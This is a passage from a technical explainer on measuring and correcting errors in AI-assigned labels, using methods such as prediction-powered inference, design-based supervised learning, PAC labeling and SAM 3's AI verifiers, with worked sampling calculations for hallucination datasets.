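Zhu and Gligorić tested PPI on labels that GPT-4o-mini assigned to 900 TikTok videos and 900 clips from the television series *Friends*. To save money, they gave the model each video's transcript and a few of its frames arranged in one image. They used 100 human labels for each correction.

The TikTok analysis estimated the share of videos under each of 18 hashtags. GPT-4o-mini assigned "funnyvideos" to 10.7% of the videos, more than twice the true 5.0%. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) lowered the estimate to 7.0%, with a confidence interval from 3.1% to 11.0%. The intervals for all 18 hashtags contained the true share. But the corrected estimate was closer to the true share than GPT-4o-mini's estimate for only nine hashtags, and farther from it for eight. When the AI's error is small, a correction based on 100 labels can add more error than it removes.

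Zhu and Gligorić tested whether main characters in *Friends* express negative sentiment more often than supporting characters. Human labels gave a regression coefficient of +0.27, meaning that main characters do. The most accurate AI setup, which used only the transcript, gave −0.43, a statistically significant result in the wrong direction. Zhu and Gligorić attribute this to dialogue cues that differ between main and supporting characters. A developer therefore shouldn't choose a labeler by accuracy alone.

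PPI gave +0.19, which has the right sign. This avoided a false conclusion, but the interval, from −1.0 to 1.5, was too wide to establish the true one. Zhu and Gligorić recommend about 100 human labels for estimating shares and at least 200 for regressions. With 200 labels, the estimated coefficient had a standard deviation of 0.41 across samples, which is larger than the effect itself. With 500 labels, the standard deviation was 0.20.

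The TikTok results also depend on the reference labels, which were hashtags that creators chose, sometimes to attract viewers. The corrected shares therefore describe how creators tagged their videos, not necessarily what the videos show.

### Checking each type of error

An overall check can hide large differences between types of label. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) compared AI and human labels for photographs of faces. The 95% interval for agreement was 74–85% overall, but 89–95% for objective labels and 62–73% for subjective ones.

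Rare types of hallucination need more checks than a random sample usually provides. In VisionHall, 9.1% of real errors were wrong relations, such as cups on the wrong side of a kettle. If that share applies to the example and each hallucinated sentence has one error, 1,820 of the 100,000 sentences contain a wrong relation. A random sample of 400 would include about seven of them. Finding 100 would take about 5,500 random checks, or about 17,000 if only 6.5% of sentences were hallucinated.

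Targeted sampling finds wrong relations with far fewer checks. Suppose 10,000 sentences contain a word such as "left" or "behind", and these include all the wrong relations. Checking 400 of them would turn up about 73 wrong relations instead of seven. The developer could then check 200 of the other 90,000 sentences. To estimate an overall rate, each check in the first group must represent 25 sentences and each check in the second 450. DSL makes this adjustment through π, so the developer must record how likely each sentence was to be chosen.

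The sample also has to include unflagged sentences, because any hallucinations the labeler missed are among them. Checking only flagged sentences would measure only how many are false alarms.

#### When a check finds no errors

A set of labels can contain errors even when a spot check finds none. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent checks is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no errors in 400 checks, the rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 750 wrong labels in 100,000. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 checks without an error.

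For sensitivity, *n* is the number of hallucinations in the sample, not the number of sentences checked. If the labeler catches all seven wrong relations in a random sample of 400 sentences, it could still be missing up to 35% of wrong relations overall. That figure is the exact limit, used here because the 3/*n* rule is too rough for such a small *n*.

Published checks of multimodal hallucination datasets are often small enough for this uncertainty to matter. The intervals below assume random samples.

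| Dataset | What people checked | Judged correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVFH-Bench | 200 AI grades | 95.5% | 92–98% |
| HalluScope | 100 items with AI labels | 86% | 78–91% |
| HalDec-Bench | 539 sentences with human labels | 97% | 95–98% |

The share of wrong labels in HalluScope could plausibly be between 9% and 22%. PVFH-Bench's check covered 50 responses from each of four tasks, so even if it found no errors on a task, the true error rate there could be as high as about 6%. Each error rate also combines missed hallucinations with false alarms, so it can't be used to calculate a corrected hallucination rate.

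### When checkers share the anchor's mistakes

So far, this example has assumed that the checkers are always right. Suppose instead that they follow the instructions used for the anchor, which led annotators to accept wrong directions. The labeler learned to accept them too. If a wrong direction is the only error in 2,000 of the 20,000 hallucinated sentences, the checkers will mark those 2,000 as accurate.

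The corrected rate then settles at 18% instead of the true 20%. The labeler's sensitivity also appears to be 89% instead of 80%, because it catches 16,000 of the 20,000 hallucinations but the checkers recognize only 18,000. More checks narrow the interval around the wrong rate. With 4,000 checks, the 95% interval from tuned PPI would run from about 17.1% to 18.9%, which excludes the true rate.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested how labeling errors bias regression estimates in simulations with 50,000 items. Two coders labeled about 10% of the items, some of which were hard for both the coders and the AI. The true regression coefficient was 1. Methods that treated the AI's or the coders' labels as correct, including ordinary design-based supervised learning with a majority label, underestimated it by 0.41 to 0.85, and none of their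 95% intervals contained the true value. Majority voting didn't help because the coders made the same mistakes on hard items.

The average estimate of the overall rate was much better, with DSL using the majority label off by less than 1 point, presumably because the coders' misses and false alarms nearly canceled out. A developer could therefore get a good overall rate from checkers' labels but be badly wrong about where hallucinations occur when using the same labels.

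Chew and Williams propose having an expert review a random sample of the items that coders have checked. They apply the DSL correction twice, first using the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then using those corrected labels to correct the AI's. This removed nearly all the bias. The typical error was also 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone, except in the hardest simulation, where the coders' labels added almost nothing.

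One suggestion is to have people check 10% to 20% of the items and an expert review 10% to 25% of those, focusing on items where the checkers disagree. But the expert also has to see some items on which they agree, since both checkers may have accepted the same error, such as a wrong "left". The expert can also be wrong, and that bias then carries over into the method.

ANAH and *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed checkers the AI labels, which can also lead checkers to accept the labeler's mistakes. Blind labeling, where checkers don't see the AI labels, avoids this, but it can't help them recognize an error they were instructed to accept.

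### Sending uncertain labels to people

To correct individual labels, people have to review more of the dataset, and the number of errors they fix depends heavily on which items they check. In the example, checking 24,000 random sentences would fix about 2,900 wrong labels, while checking the 24,000 flagged sentences would fix all 8,000 false alarms. The remaining 4,000 errors would all be missed hallucinations.

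If the labeler reports how uncertain it is, the developer can accept its confident labels and send the others to people. The difficulty is where to set the threshold. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, choose it in four steps:

1. The developer picks a maximum share of wrong labels for the finished dataset, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 1 in 20.
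2. Experts label a random sample.
3. For each possible threshold, the method calculates a cautious upper estimate of how many wrong labels the dataset would contain if the developer accepted every AI label below that level of uncertainty.
4. Experts label everything from the first threshold at which this estimate exceeds the limit.

The next table compares this with a fixed rule that sends an item to experts when the model's uncertainty is 10% or more. The limit was 5%. GPT-4o labeled the texts, and an older image classifier labeled ImageNet, a standard photo collection.

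| Task | Wrong with AI labels only | Expert labels saved, fixed rule | Wrong, fixed rule | Expert labels saved, new method | Wrong, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 50.4% | 7.1% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 62.5% | 10.1% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 17.8% | 3.0% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 60.3% | 3.2% | 59.6% | 4.7% |

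Each error rate given for the new method is the level that 95% of its 1,000 runs stayed at or below. The fixed rule exceeded the 5% limit on two of the four tasks, and a developer couldn't have known which two without human labels. The savings depended on how well the model's uncertainty predicted its mistakes. Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article raised the savings on political bias from 14% with GPT-4o alone to 42%.

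A 5% limit on wrong labels can still leave most hallucinations undetected when they are rare. In a set of 100,000 sentences with 6,500 hallucinations, all 5,000 wrong labels could be missed hallucinations, which would be 77% of the hallucinations in the set. The errors are also concentrated in the labels that people didn't review. On ImageNet, up to about 8% of the accepted AI labels were wrong. Some methods control this share directly, according to *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), a paper on labeling cells in microscope images.

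Reviewing only the labels the labeler is uncertain about also misses the errors it makes confidently. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is always wrong but confident on one group of items and always right but uncertain on another. Experts who reviewed only the uncertain items would find nothing to fix. A labeler trained to accept wrong directions could make the same kind of confident error, so the developer needs to check some accepted labels at random, however confident the labeler is.

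### SAM 3's AI verifiers

Meta divided the work similarly to build training data for SAM 3, a model that outlines every object in an image that matches a short phrase. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which one AI model suggests phrases and another draws the outlines. Each result then goes through two checks. For the phrase "cup" in the kitchen photograph, mask verification tests whether each outline fits a cup well, and exhaustivity verification tests whether both cups have an outline. People correct the results that fail the second check.

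At first, people did both checks, producing 4.3 million pairs of images and phrases. Meta then trained versions of Llama 3.2 on these human decisions and used them for both checks. This roughly doubled the speed and let people concentrate on correcting difficult cases. The next phase added 122 million pairs. Carion and colleagues describe the models as close to human accuracy, but the doubling in speed doesn't measure the quality of the labels.

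The mask verifier worked on new kinds of images without further training, while the exhaustivity verifier needed some new human labels for each kind. The exhaustivity verifier may have transferred less well because noticing a missing outline requires searching the whole image. Checking a caption for hallucinations can require the same kind of search, since a claim that there are two cups is accurate only if there isn't a third.

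SAM 3's AI verifiers drew on far more human labels than any of the hallucination projects had, and their task was narrower than checking a caption. Even so, Meta did not treat all AI-verified labels as equal to human-checked ones. It produced a dataset of 1.4 billion outlines without human involvement, used it in an early stage of training, and left it out of the later stage that relied on the highest-quality labels.
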